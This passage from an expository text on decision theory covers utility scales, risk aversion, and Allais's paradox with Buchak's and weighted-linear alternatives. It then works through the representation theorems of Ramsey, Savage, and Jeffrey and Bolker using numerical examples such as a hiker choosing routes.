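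The exact wording of the conditions matters. Li's *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents a version of the theorem for Lean 4, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Li's continuity condition also covers the case where A and B are equally preferred, and requires some mixture of A with the worse option C to be strictly better than B. If B is A itself, this contradicts independence, which implies that replacing part of A with something worse makes it worse. Only someone who is indifferent between all lotteries can therefore satisfy Li's conditions as stated. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its conditions even if they are far stronger than their author intended.

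The choice of 1 and 0 for the top and bottom of the hiker's scale was free. If we had given the view 5 and the soaking 1, her indifference would have put the walk at 3.8, which is again seven tenths of the way up. Any two functions that represent her preferences in this way are related by

u′ = a · u + b

where a is positive. Here a is 4 and b is 1.

### What the numbers leave out

The zero point is arbitrary, so giving a soaking a utility of 0 doesn't mean it is worthless to her. A high utility also doesn't have to mean pleasure, as her climb to check on the sheep showed.

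They also don't allow comparisons between people. Suppose the hiker's brother has exactly the same preferences as she does, including over lotteries. The same utility function then represents both of them. But she may love the view and hate the soaking, while he finds all three outcomes slightly dull. So we can't infer that getting a pleasant walk instead of a soaking would matter as much to him as to her. Anyone who wants to add up different people's utilities needs some other way to put them on a common scale.

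The scale also combines how much someone values goods with how she feels about risk, which many people want to separate. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, compares Alice, who needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little else to buy, with Bob, who values a second $50 as much as the first but doesn't like to risk ending up with nothing. Both prefer $50 to a coin toss for $100 or nothing. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $100 a utility of 1, expected utility theory must give $50 a utility above 0.5 for both of them. Stefánsson and Bradley (2019), in *What is risk aversion*, explain that this follows from how von Neumann and Morgenstern measure utility. Someone averse to risk with money must have a concave utility function, on which each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

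That describes Alice correctly, but not Bob. In 1936 Franz Alt showed how to construct an interval scale without lotteries. If Bob compared the step from $0 to $50 directly with the step from $50 to $100, he would call them equal and put $50 halfway between $0 and $100 on the scale.

Economists have usually replied that utility only represents choices, so it does not matter if the function mixes two attitudes. Stefánsson reports two objections. The first is that we often want to explain a choice by saying that someone made it because it had the highest expected utility. The second is that an adviser who recommends a risky option because it maximises expected utility needs utilities that don't depend on what the client already prefers among risky options.

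The economists' reply also requires a single utility function to fit all of a person's choices, and in 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed how difficult that can be. Suppose that Bob, however rich he was, would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If he maximises expected utility with a concave function, he must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount at all. Roughly, he would refuse the small gamble at every level of wealth only if the value of an extra dollar fell to at most 10/11 of what it was each time his wealth rose by $210. Even an unlimited gain would then be worth no more to him than 2,310 times the value he now places on an extra dollar, so he would not risk losing $2,310 for it. Rabin's more exact argument lowers that figure to $1,000. Hardly anyone is so cautious about large gains, but many people refuse small gambles like the first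 one. Rabin suggested that they do so because they mind losses more than they value equal gains.

### A small chance of death

Continuity implies that no outcome is so bad that a person should refuse every gamble that might lead to it. If she prefers gaining $10 to keeping what she has, and keeping what she has to dying, there must be some chance of death small enough that she would accept it for $10. Many people who deny this would still cross a street to pick up a $10 note, despite the tiny risk that a car will kill them.

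No single refusal can show that someone violates continuity. A person who won't take a one-in-a-million risk of death for $10 may still take a one-in-a-billion risk. To violate continuity, she has to refuse however small the risk is, like the walker who puts any gain in safety above any gain in scenery. She would never cross the street to pick up a $10 note if crossing added anything to her chance of dying. Her other aims would matter only when two options were exactly equally safe, which hardly ever happens.

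Some philosophers nevertheless defend lexicographic utilities for catastrophic risks, as a way to make the precautionary principle exact. Roughly, this principle is that people should err on the side of caution when a policy might lead to disaster. Stefánsson has objected that their theory is too sensitive to trivial differences when the harm comes in degrees, as it does in public health, and they have replied to him. The objection seems strong when people apply the theory to everyday risks, but weaker when officials use it only as a rough guide because they know too little to calculate expected utilities.

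### Allais's tickets

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known objection to independence in 1953. In a version with modest prizes, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets at random, and the player chooses between L₁ and L₂ and then, separately, between L₃ and L₄.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L₁** | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| **L₂** | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
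| **L₃** | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| **L₄** | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L₂ to L₁ and L₃ to L₄. They don't want to risk getting nothing when they could have $2,400 for certain. With L₃ or L₄ they will probably get nothing anyway, so a larger prize seems worth a slightly higher chance of that.

These preferences violate independence. In each choice, the two lotteries differ only on tickets 1 to 34. Let M be the gamble those tickets offer in L₁ and L₃, a 1/34 chance of nothing and a 33/34 chance of $2,500. L₁ is a 0.34 chance of M and a 0.66 chance of $2,400, and L₂ replaces M with $2,400. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers L₂ to L₁ to prefer $2,400 to M. L₃ is a 0.34 chance of M and a 0.66 chance of nothing, and L₄ again replaces M with $2,400, so anyone who prefers L₃ to L₄ must prefer M to $2,400.

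The same conflict appears in the utilities. After we cancel what the lotteries share, the preference for L₂ requires

0.34 · u($2,400) > 0.33 · u($2,500) + 0.01 · u($0)

and the preference for L₃ requires the opposite inequality. No utility function satisfies both, however concave it is.

### A mistake or a poor description

Savage himself made Allais's choices at first, but later concluded that they were a mistake and reasoned his way back to his own theory. The table shows how someone might do this. If the ticket is above 34, the player's choice makes no difference to what she gets, and if it is 34 or below, both choices are between the same prizes. Defenders of independence add that prizes on different tickets can't complement each other the way a left shoe complements a right one, because the player will receive only one of them.

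However, L₂ guarantees $2,400, and she can't see that guarantee by looking at one column at a time, because it is a feature of the whole lottery. Savage's reasoning should persuade someone who overlooked the shared column, but it gives someone who saw the column and wanted the guarantee less reason to change her mind.

Another response is that winning nothing in L₁ is a worse outcome than winning nothing in L₃, because the player could have had $2,400 for certain and will regret her choice. If we write the outcome in L₁ as "$0 and regret", the two choices no longer contain the same alternatives, and Allais's preferences satisfy independence. Bradley and Stefánsson have developed a theory in which the value of getting nothing can depend on what the player would have got had she chosen otherwise. Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that expected utility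 theory can be made to accommodate every preference that Buchak's rival theory can.

The limits on splitting Maurice's day at home apply here too, but regret is one of the better reasons to split an outcome because it makes the outcome worse to live through. However, someone might make Allais's choices without expecting any regret, simply because she thinks a guaranteed $2,400 serves her aims better than a gamble with a slightly higher average. For her, "$0 and regret" would be a false description of what happens if she draws ticket 1.

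### Buchak's risk-weighted rule

Buchak's solution is to keep the outcomes as they are and change the rule that combines them. Order a gamble's outcomes from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ, and let qᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The gamble's risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u(x₁) + r(q₂) · [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(qₙ) · [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

To value a gamble, a person starts with the worst result she could get and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(q), where q is her chance of doing at least that well. The function r never falls as q rises, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(q) = q, the rule is the same as expected utility. If r(q) = q², a coin toss for $100 or nothing is worth only $25 to Bob, who values each dollar equally. Buchak takes r to represent how far someone is willing to risk a worse result for the chance of a better one, which she considers neither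 a belief nor a desire.

Applied to Allais's lotteries, with utility equal to the amount of money, the rule gives

REU(L₁) = r(0.99) · 2,400 + r(0.33) · 100

REU(L₂) = 2,400

REU(L₃) = r(0.33) · 2,500

REU(L₄) = r(0.34) · 2,400

The results depend on how cautious the player is.

| Risk function | L₁ | L₂ | L₃ | L₄ | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **r(q) = q** | 2,409 | 2,400 | 825 | 816 | L₁ and L₃ |
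| **r(q) = q¹·²** | 2,397.7 | 2,400 | 660.9 | 657.6 | L₂ and L₃ |
| **r(q) = q²** | 2,363.1 | 2,400 | 272.3 | 277.4 | L₂ and L₄ |

Only the middle row has Allais's pattern. A player with r(q) = q² is so cautious that she also gives up the chance of $2,500 in the second choice. For any utility function, the pattern requires

r(0.34) − r(0.33) < 1 − r(0.99)

So raising a chance from 99 to 100 per cent has to count for more than raising it from 33 to 34 per cent. People express this attitude when they say they want the guarantee.

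Buchak's rule also changes the utility that the hiker's calibration gives the walk. If she is indifferent between the walk and a 0.7 chance of the view, the walk's utility is r(0.7), which is 0.49 if r(q) = q². Her choice between ridge and valley stays the same at any chance of a storm, because r(0.8) is still higher than r(0.7) and r(0.6) is still lower. We can distinguish the two theories only with more complicated lotteries. Buchak gives conditions on preferences that determine the utilities and the risk function separately, which lets us distinguish Alice from Bob. One of these conditions is a restricted form of independence that applies only to gambles whose outcomes put the possible states in the same order from worst to best.

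Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, doubt that the theory can explain Allais's choices once outcomes are fully described. A player who gets $2,400 for certain is still uncertain about the rest of her life, so L₂ is also a gamble. Drawing ticket 1 in L₁ need not lead to the worst life she could have, either. They find that the model in Buchak's book is risk-seeking when these details are filled in one natural way. The objection is serious because Buchak treats the guarantee of $2,400 as a reason for Allais's choices, and it is a guarantee only in a small world where sums of money are the final outcomes. Buchak defended the model the same year, in *Replies to Commentators*.

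### Weighted-linear utility

Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, object that Buchak's rule violates betweenness, the condition that someone who is indifferent between two options must also be indifferent to letting chance decide between them. With r(q) = q², Bob is indifferent between $25 and the coin toss for $100 or nothing. Now suppose another coin decides which of the two he gets. He has a 1/4 chance of nothing, a 1/2 chance of $25 and a 1/4 chance of $100, and the rule values this at

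r(0.75) · 25 + r(0.25) · 75 = 18.75

He would therefore pay up to $6.25 to avoid a random choice between two things he values equally, which is hard to defend.

*Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability* (1994) reports that people in experiments often violate betweenness too, though less systematically when they see the mixture laid out in two stages. Perhaps some of them would accept the condition if they noticed that it applied.

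Williamson and Bottomley prefer weighted-linear utility theory, which gives each outcome a weight, w, as well as a utility. A lottery's value is

V = [p₁ · w(x₁) · u(x₁) + … + pₙ · w(xₙ) · u(xₙ)] / [p₁ · w(x₁) + … + pₙ · w(xₙ)]

If all the weights are equal, this is expected utility. Suppose again that utility equals the amount of money, but give $0 a weight of 2 and the other prizes a weight of 1. L₁ is then worth 2,409/1.01, or about 2,385, which is less than L₂'s 2,400. L₃ is worth 825/1.67, or about 494, and L₄ is worth 816/1.66, or about 492. Doubling the weight on $0 therefore gives the player Allais's preferences, L₂ over L₁ and L₃ over L₄.

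The rule satisfies betweenness because if two lotteries both have the value v, the numerator is v times the denominator in each case, and this remains true when we mix them. The weights belong to outcomes, so a person can also be cautious when gambling for millions and relaxed when gambling for loose change. Williamson and Bottomley argue that neither expected utility nor Buchak's rule allows this.

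The theory needs some restriction on how quickly weights can change from one outcome to the next. Suppose $0 and $2,400 each have a weight of 1 but $1 has a weight of 100. A coin toss between $2,400 and nothing is then worth $1,200, while a toss between $2,400 and $1 is worth about $25, so adding a dollar to the worse prize makes the gamble much less attractive.

### Choosing after part of the draw

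Defenders of independence also argue that people who violate it can't carry out their own plans. Suppose the organiser of Allais's lottery first announces whether the ticket is above 34. The player gets $2,400 if it is, and otherwise chooses between $2,400 and the gamble M. At the start she prefers the plan to take the money, which amounts to L₂, to the plan to gamble, which amounts to L₁. In a second game, the only difference is that tickets above 34 pay nothing. There she prefers the plan to gamble, since it amounts to L₃.

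When she comes to choose, she is in the same position in both games, with 34 tickets remaining and a choice between $2,400 and M. If she now prefers to gamble, she will abandon her plan in the first game, and if she prefers the money, she will abandon it in the second.

This can cost her money. A player who follows Buchak's rule with r(q) = q¹·² values M at about $2,412, so she would gamble. In the first game she can foresee this at the start, when L₁ is worth only $2,397.70 to her. She would therefore pay $2 in advance to give up the later choice and receive $2,400 whatever happens. This leaves her with $2,398, when she could have waited and taken the full $2,400. The weighted-linear player values M at about $2,357, so she would take the money and has the corresponding problem in the second game. The economist Peter Hammond argued more generally that only someone who maximises expected utility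 can always expect to carry out the plan that looks best at the start.

Mark Machina and Edward McClennen replied that the player should keep to her plan, which is called resolute choice. The usual objection is that this asks people to act against what they prefer at the time. Machina answers that the player's preferences at the second stage should still depend on the risks she has already run. She valued L₂ because it guaranteed $2,400 in the whole game, and taking the money completes that guarantee. Buchak accepts that people who follow her rule will sometimes pay to avoid free information. She argues that this can be rational when they need to act, even if gathering evidence is always sensible for someone who only wants to know the truth.

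Machina's reply is more plausible here than the same advice was for the job applicant with cyclic preferences. An argument for independence that assumes only the remaining possibilities matter won't persuade someone who cares about a gamble's overall risk, because she already rejects that assumption. But she then has to treat identical choices differently depending on what the eliminated tickets would have paid. If she reaches the second stage and finds that she cares only about the 34 remaining tickets, she has a good reason to revise one of her original preferences.

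## Deriving beliefs from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to lotteries, whose probabilities are given. A hiker isn't given the probability of a storm, but some of her preferences depend on how likely she thinks one is, and an observer can use them to infer her probability. Suppose he lets her choose between winning a prize if there is a storm on Saturday and winning the same prize if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 is red. She bets on the storm when 10 of the balls are red, and on drawing a red ball when 90 are. If she is indifferent when 40 are red, her probability of a storm is 0.4.

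This method assumes that her answer would be the same for any prize, as the lecture notes *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* point out. If she matched the storm to 40 balls for a bar of chocolate and to 60 for a holiday, no single number would represent her opinion. The prize must also be worth as much to her in a storm as in fair weather. An umbrella would be a bad prize, because she might bet on the storm just to have the umbrella when she needed it.

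Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, describes a test that deals with this second problem. A man is about to open two eggs, one brown and one white. Savage offers him a dollar if he picks one and it turns out to be good. If he picks the brown egg, he thinks it more likely to be good than the white one. Savage also promises to exchange both eggs for good ones whatever happens, so the man will have the same breakfast in every case and only the dollar depends on his guess.

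Savage preferred this to asking the man how confident he felt, because he thought a state of mind that showed only in what people said would be irrelevant to a theory of decision. He was still willing to ask people what they would choose, since real offers are expensive and he mainly wanted a way for people to check their own decisions.

### Ramsey's neutral proposition

The urn gives the right answer only if the hiker thinks every ball equally likely to be drawn. Ramsey's method of 1926 does not start from any probabilities. It starts from an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth makes no difference to the agent in itself. For the hiker, this might be that a certain coin lands heads. She prefers a painting to a book, and the observer offers her two gambles. The first gives her the painting if the coin lands heads and the book if it lands tails, and the second reverses the prizes.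 If she thought heads more likely she would take the first, and if she thought tails more likely she would take the second. So if she is indifferent, her probability of heads, h, must be 1/2. In symbols, her indifference means that

h · u(painting) + (1 − h) · u(book) = h · u(book) + (1 − h) · u(painting)

which simplifies to

(2h − 1) · [u(painting) − u(book)] = 0

The second factor is not zero, because she prefers the painting, so h is 1/2.

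The observer can now use the coin to measure her utilities. Suppose she is indifferent between a gamble that gives her the painting if heads and nothing if tails, and one that gives her the lamp if heads and the book if tails. Then the painting exceeds the lamp in utility by as much as the book exceeds nothing. Such comparisons mark out equal steps on a scale. If they put the painting at 10, the book at 4 and nothing at 0, he can work out her probability of a storm. If she is indifferent between having the book for certain and having the painting only if there is a storm, that probability multiplied by 10 must equal 4, so it is 0.4.

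The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* add that his definition assumes that the probabilities of a proposition and its negation sum to 1. The calculation also assumes that the person maximises expected utility, so it measures the beliefs of someone who already fits the theory. Ramsey listed axioms meant to specify which preferences fit the theory, but he only sketched the proof. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he stopped treating subjective probability as a psychological quantity and described it as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility.

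Neutral propositions are also harder to find than the coin example suggests. A fully described outcome includes how the coin landed, so to swap the prizes the observer needs a second outcome that is exactly as good and differs only in how the coin landed. In *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott (2017) proves a Ramsey-style theorem that doesn't require neutral propositions.

### Acts, states and the sure-thing principle

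Savage's theory has been much more influential than Ramsey's. In it, the agent ranks acts. Each act assigns an outcome to every state, like a row of the hiker's table. In Savage's example, a man making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. If the egg is rotten, breaking it into the bowl leaves him with no omelette, while breaking it into the saucer leaves him with a five-egg omelette and a saucer to wash.

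The man may not know whether one rotten egg would spoil the other five. Savage handles this by expanding the set of states to four, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the others. If the man might go on to make toast or take his family to a restaurant, "break it into the bowl" becomes several acts, each with its own plan for what to do if the eggs are spoiled. An act in this sense is a policy for every contingency, and the agent chooses it once.

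Savage put six conditions on preferences between acts:

1. The ranking of acts is complete and transitive.
2. If two acts have the same outcomes in some states, the agent's preference between them does not depend on what those shared outcomes are. This is the sure-thing principle.
3. Her ranking of outcomes is the same in every event that she does not regard as virtually impossible.
4. If she would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, she would do the same with any other prize.
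5. She is not indifferent between all acts.
6. If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing either act's outcome on any one of them, to anything at all, would leave her preference as it was.

He added a seventh for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

Savage introduced the sure-thing principle with a businessman who is thinking of buying some property just before a presidential election. The man finds that he would buy it if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would. He therefore buys it without waiting for the result. To state the principle without mentioning what anyone knows, Savage compared pairs of acts. Here are four bets on Saturday's weather:

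| | Sun | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **f** | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| **g** | $40 | $40 | $0 |
| **f′** | $100 | $0 | $40 |
| **g′** | $40 | $40 | $40 |

The upper and lower pairs differ only in what they pay if it snows, and within each pair that payment is the same. Anyone who prefers f to g must therefore prefer f′ to g′. This requirement applies the idea behind independence to bets without stated probabilities, and it faces the same objection. A person who makes Allais's choices may prefer f to g and still prefer g′ to f′, because g′ guarantees her $40.

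The third condition can look false until the outcomes are described properly. Savage imagined someone choosing whether to buy a bathing suit or a tennis racket for a picnic. She prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if she learned there would be no water nearby. Savage replied that the outcomes are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while everyone else swims, rather than owning a bathing suit. News about the location does not change how she ranks these outcomes.

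The fourth condition ensures that the urn test gives the same answer whatever the prize. People may break it because they do not bother to think when only a penny is at stake. Savage dealt with this by pretending that thinking takes no effort, which he admitted was far from true.

### From preferences to probabilities

The first five conditions let Savage define comparative belief in terms of preference. An event E is at least as likely for the agent as an event F if and only if she ranks getting a prize if E occurs at least as high as getting the same prize if F occurs. The resulting order of events behaves as an order of probabilities should. It is complete and transitive, nothing is less likely than the impossible event, and the certain event is more likely than the impossible one. If a third event overlaps with neither of two events, adding it to both does not change how they compare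 in likelihood.

These properties do not guarantee that numbers can represent the order. In 1959, Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed that even with finitely many states, all the properties can hold when no assignment of probabilities matches the order. The sixth condition rules out such cases by ensuring that the states can be divided into events as unlikely as needed. For instance, the hiker can divide a storm according to how a long series of coin tosses would turn out. Savage proved that with this condition added, she can divide the states into any number of equally likely events.

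She can divide the states into 1,024 equally likely events, which work like the balls in the urn. If she finds a storm more likely than 409 of them together but less likely than 410, her probability of a storm is between 0.3994 and 0.4004. Finer divisions narrow the range until only one number is left. Once every event has a probability, acts become lotteries, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's method gives the utilities.

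Savage's theorem says that if an agent's preferences satisfy his conditions, there are a probability function P and a utility function u such that

f ≽ g if and only if EU(f) ≥ EU(g)

where EU is the formula from the hiker's first table. P is unique, and u is unique except for its zero point and unit.

### Acts that nobody could perform

To get this result, Savage needed the agent to rank every assignment of outcomes to states. The hiker's table has two states and three outcomes, which makes nine acts. She can perform only two of them, the ridge walk and the valley walk. The others include one that gets her soaked whatever the weather, and one that gets her soaked in fair weather but gives her a view in a storm. Five states and ten outcomes would make 100,000 acts.

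Their number also makes it hard to discover her ranking by watching her choose. Savage gave the example of a hot man who can have a swim, a shower or a beer. If he takes the swim, we don't learn how he ranks the other two. Asking him again after the swim would be a different test, because he would have cooled off. W. Allen Wallis suggested having the man rank all three, drawing two at random, and giving him whichever of the two he had ranked higher. This gives him a reason to rank all three sincerely. But the method requires an experimenter who can provide the options, and no experimenter can offer the hiker a view in a storm.

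She can imagine some of the odd acts, such as one that leaves her soaked in fair weather, by thinking of a burst water main. But other combinations of outcome and state are contradictory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone buying lemonade for the weekend, who will enjoy it more if the weather is hot. To satisfy the third condition, the shopper's outcomes have to mention the weather, as in "lemonade on a hot day". Savage then requires her to rank an act that results in "lemonade on a hot day" in the state where the day is cold. The more carefully a theorist describes the outcomes to make the conditions plausible, the more of these contradictions he creates. This is a worse problem than the imaginary choices Dreier used to test Maurice's preferences, because Maurice could at least understand what he had to compare.

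### States that depend on the choice

The businessman's reasoning also fails if his purchase could affect the election. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a smoker who enjoys smoking is deciding whether to quit, and how long she lives is one of the things that matter to her. Suppose her utilities are these:

| | Long life | Short life |
|---|---|---|
| **Smoke** | 10 | 2 |
| **Quit** | 9 | 1 |

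Smoking is better by 1 in each column, so whatever single probability she gives to a long life, smoking has the higher expected utility under Savage's formula. But quitting would make a long life more likely. If her chance of one is 0.5 if she smokes and 0.8 if she quits, smoking is worth 6 on average and quitting is worth 7.4.

Savage's theory can reach the sensible answer if a woman deciding whether to smoke chooses different states. The states might describe how her body would respond to smoking, which her decision does not affect, instead of how long she will live. But Savage wanted to derive her beliefs from her preferences, and we must already know something about her beliefs to find states she considers independent of her choice. This matters little in practice, because an adviser can ask her what she believes, but it matters more to an economist who claims to learn her beliefs from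 her choices alone.

### When the weather changes what things are worth

The urn test relies on the assumption that the prize is worth the same in every state, and Savage's theorem relies on a similar one. Suppose the hiker's utilities are 10 for the view, 7 for the pleasant walk and 0 for the soaking, and her probability of a storm is 0.4. Now imagine someone else whose probability of a storm is 0.5. Everything matters less to her in a storm and more in fair weather, so her utilities are the hiker's multiplied by 0.8 in a storm and by 1.2 in fair weather.

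| | Hiker | Second woman |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability of fair weather** | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **Probability of a storm** | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **View in fair weather** | 10 | 12 |
| **Walk in fair weather** | 7 | 8.4 |
| **Walk in a storm** | 7 | 5.6 |
| **Soaking in a storm** | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected utility of the ridge** | 6 | 6 |
| **Expected utility of the valley** | 7 | 7 |

The two women also agree on the other seven acts and on any bet about the weather, because expected utility depends only on the product of probability and utility, and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 while 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. The second woman also matches the storm to 40 red balls, even though she thinks it has an even chance, because she discounts a prize she would receive in a storm.

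Savage's third condition allows her preferences because it requires only that she rank the outcomes in the same order in both kinds of weather, not that the differences between them stay the same size. The fourth condition allows them too, because the weather rescales the value of every prize by the same factor. His theorem gives both women a storm probability of 0.4 only because it uses a utility function that is the same in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* explains that Savage's probabilities are unique only under the implicit assumption that an act with a constant outcome has constant utility.

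Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *State-Dependent Utilities*, add that there may be several reasonable choices of what to treat as constant in value, each leading to a different "unique" probability. For example, suppose a euro will be worth either one dollar or two, and a trader is indifferent between winning a dollar if the first rate occurs and winning a dollar if the second does. If dollars have constant value, her probability for each rate is 1/2. But a euro buys twice as many dollars at the second rate, so she values winning two euros at the first rate the same as winning one at the second. If euros have constant value, the same preferences give probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3.

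*State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* (Wakker and Zank 1999) drops the fourth condition and lets each state have its own utility function. Its theorem still represents preferences by adding up a value for each state, but it does not separate each value into a probability and a utility. The combined values are enough to predict which bets the hiker will accept. To find out whether she expects a storm, an observer needs evidence beyond her choices between acts about how much she cares what happens in a storm. She could tell him, or he could use a prize like Savage's dollar if he has reason to think a storm won't affect its value to her.

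### Ranking propositions

Richard Jeffrey's theory does not divide the world into states, outcomes and acts. Everything the agent believes or wants is a proposition, including her own acts, which are propositions she can make true. The hiker ranks "I walk the ridge" in the same list as "there is a storm" and "the hut is open".

Jeffrey's formula for desirability, a weighted average over the ways a proposition could be true, takes this form for two incompatible propositions p and q:

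Des(p or q) = [P(p) · Des(p) + P(q) · Des(q)] / [P(p) + P(q)]

The smoker can use her original table in this theory, because the weights for each act, smoking or quitting, are her probabilities given that she does it. Jeffrey's formula yields 6 and 7.4 without any search for independent states. She also doesn't have to rank contradictions, since the ranking excludes impossible propositions. However, the formula uses the same weights whether an act causes a result or is only a sign of it, and critics think this sometimes leads to bad advice.

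The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for this theory in the 1960s. It assumes that the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and that every proposition can be divided further, for example by specifying how a coin would land. The theorem depends mainly on two other conditions.

**Averaging** applies to incompatible propositions p and q. If the agent prefers p to q, she must rank "p or q" between them, and if she is indifferent between p and q, she must be indifferent between "p or q" and each of them. For example, news that the hiker will have either a view or a soaking is worse than news of the view and better than news of the soaking. Averaging resembles the sure-thing principle but is weaker and does not rule out Allais's choices.

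**Impartiality** serves the same purpose as Savage's fourth condition. Suppose the hiker is indifferent between "the bus is late" and "the bus is early", which both have a desirability of 0 and a probability of 0.1. A third proposition, "the bus is on time and free", has a desirability of 10 and a probability of 0.3. "Late or free" then has a desirability of 3/0.4, or 7.5, and so does "early or free". If an early bus had a probability of 0.2, the desirability of "early or free" would be only 3/0.5, or 6, because the free bus would account for a smaller share of its probability. So if she is indifferent between "late or free" and "early or free", she must think a late bus and an early one equally likely. Impartiality then requires her to remain indifferent if the free bus is replaced by any other proposition that is incompatible with both and that she doesn't rank equally with them.

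Hardly anyone would arrive at the impartiality axiom by thinking about rational preference, and Jeffrey admitted this: "The axiom is there because we need it" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Bolker explains in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* that without the axiom, the theorem covers rankings that are too general for decision theory. When the axiom is included, every ranking the theorem covers comes from a probability function and a desirability function.

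### Two sets of beliefs for one ranking

Those functions are not unique. Suppose the weather will be sunny, dull or stormy, and compare two descriptions of the hiker:

| | Sunny | Dull | Stormy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First probability** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| **First desirability** | 4 | 0 | −3 |
| **Second probability** | 0.42 | 0.3 | 0.28 |
| **Second desirability** | 2 | 0 | −3 |

She thinks a storm more likely than sun on the first description and less likely on the second, yet both descriptions rank every combination of the three kinds of weather in the same order. "Sunny or dull" is worth 2 on the first and about 1.17 on the second, so it falls between "sunny" and "dull" on both. "Dull or stormy" is worth about −1.71 and −1.45 respectively, so it falls between "dull" and "stormy". "Sunny or stormy" is worth 0 on both, level with "dull".

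To get the second description, multiply each probability in the first by 1 + Des/10, then multiply each desirability by 0.7 and divide it by the same 1 + Des/10. The recipe also works for more detailed propositions, provided that none has a desirability of −10 or below, which would make its new probability zero or negative. If the hiker's desirabilities had neither an upper nor a lower limit, every such recipe would give some proposition a negative probability, so her probabilities would be unique.

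Savage avoids this ambiguity because his agent can compare a bet that pays a prize if it is sunny with one that pays the same prize if it is stormy. In Jeffrey's theory, "I win the prize and it is sunny" and "I win the prize and it is stormy" are different propositions, each with its own desirability, so an agent's preference between the bets depends on those desirabilities as well as on how likely she thinks sun and storm are.

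A discussion of the forum post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* describes the extra probability functions as a built-in form of imprecise belief. That seems misleading, because a hiker who can only say that the chance of fair weather is between 0.3 and 0.7 may be unable to rank her walks, whereas the hiker in this table ranks everything. The beliefs of the hiker in the table may be precise even though we can't work out what they are from her ranking.

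Economists who hold that preferences are the only evidence of belief see the ambiguity as a serious fault, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this is one reason they have largely ignored the theory. The philosopher James Joyce argues instead that we should not expect reasonable conditions on preference to settle what a person believes, and that Savage gets a unique answer only by imposing conditions that are too strong.

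### Restoring a unique probability

Joyce (1999) generalises Bolker's theorem and proves a similar result for causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they bring about rather than what they indicate. To recover unique probabilities, he proposes treating comparative belief as a separate attitude with its own conditions, instead of defining it by preference. If the hiker judges a storm more likely than sun, the second description is wrong. A full ranking of events by likelihood, unlike this single judgement, fixes the exact probabilities if it satisfies conditions such as those in Villegas (1964). Combined with Bolker's conditions on preference, the ranking also makes her desirabilities unique except for their zero point and unit.

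Richard Bradley derived beliefs from preferences alone, but in 1998 he added indicative conditionals, such as "if there is a storm, the hut is open", to the propositions that the agent ranks. If her ranking meets some further conditions, it again determines her probabilities uniquely.

The two descriptions of the hiker show why conditionals help. "There is a storm and the hut is open" tells her that there will be a storm. "If there is a storm, the hut is open" presumably leaves her opinion of the weather alone and only makes a storm less bad. Its value to her should therefore be the improvement multiplied by the probability of a storm. Suppose that, on the first description, an open hut raises the desirability of a storm from −3 to −1, and orchids in flower raise that of a sunny day from 4 to 7. She hears one of two pieces of news:

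| | If stormy, the hut is open | If sunny, the orchids are in flower |
|---|---|---|
| **First description** | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 |
| **Second description** | 0.28 × 2.22 = 0.62 | 0.42 × 0.88 = 0.37 |

If she would rather hear about the orchids, only the first description fits her. People do react to conditional news of this kind, so Bradley's addition is easier to imagine than a view in a storm.

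It also helps with the second woman, who cared less about everything in a storm. Jeffrey's agents rank "a pleasant walk in a storm" against "a pleasant walk in fair weather". The hiker would be indifferent between them, and the second woman would prefer the walk in fair weather. Neither can choose between the two, because nobody chooses the weather, so an observer who accepts only choices as evidence cannot learn these rankings. An observer who regards preferences as judgements can ask for them.

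Each kind of prospect suits a different problem. Lotteries are enough to describe a casino's bets, and Savage's acts work well for an insurer whose customers cannot influence the hazard. A patient deciding whether to give up smoking can describe her situation most directly in propositions.

| | Lotteries | Acts | Propositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Theory** | von Neumann and Morgenstern | Savage | Jeffrey and Bolker |
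| **The ridge walk** | a 0.6 chance of the view and a 0.4 chance of a soaking | the view if fair, a soaking if stormy | "I walk the ridge" |
| **Source of the probabilities** | given in advance | derived from preferences | derived from preferences, but not uniquely |
| **What the agent must rank** | every lottery over the outcomes | every assignment of outcomes to states | every proposition she considers possible |
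| **May her choice affect the chances?** | yes, since each lottery has its own | no, so the states must be independent of her acts | yes, through probabilities given the act |
| **Condition that separates the parts of a prospect** | independence | sure-thing principle | averaging |
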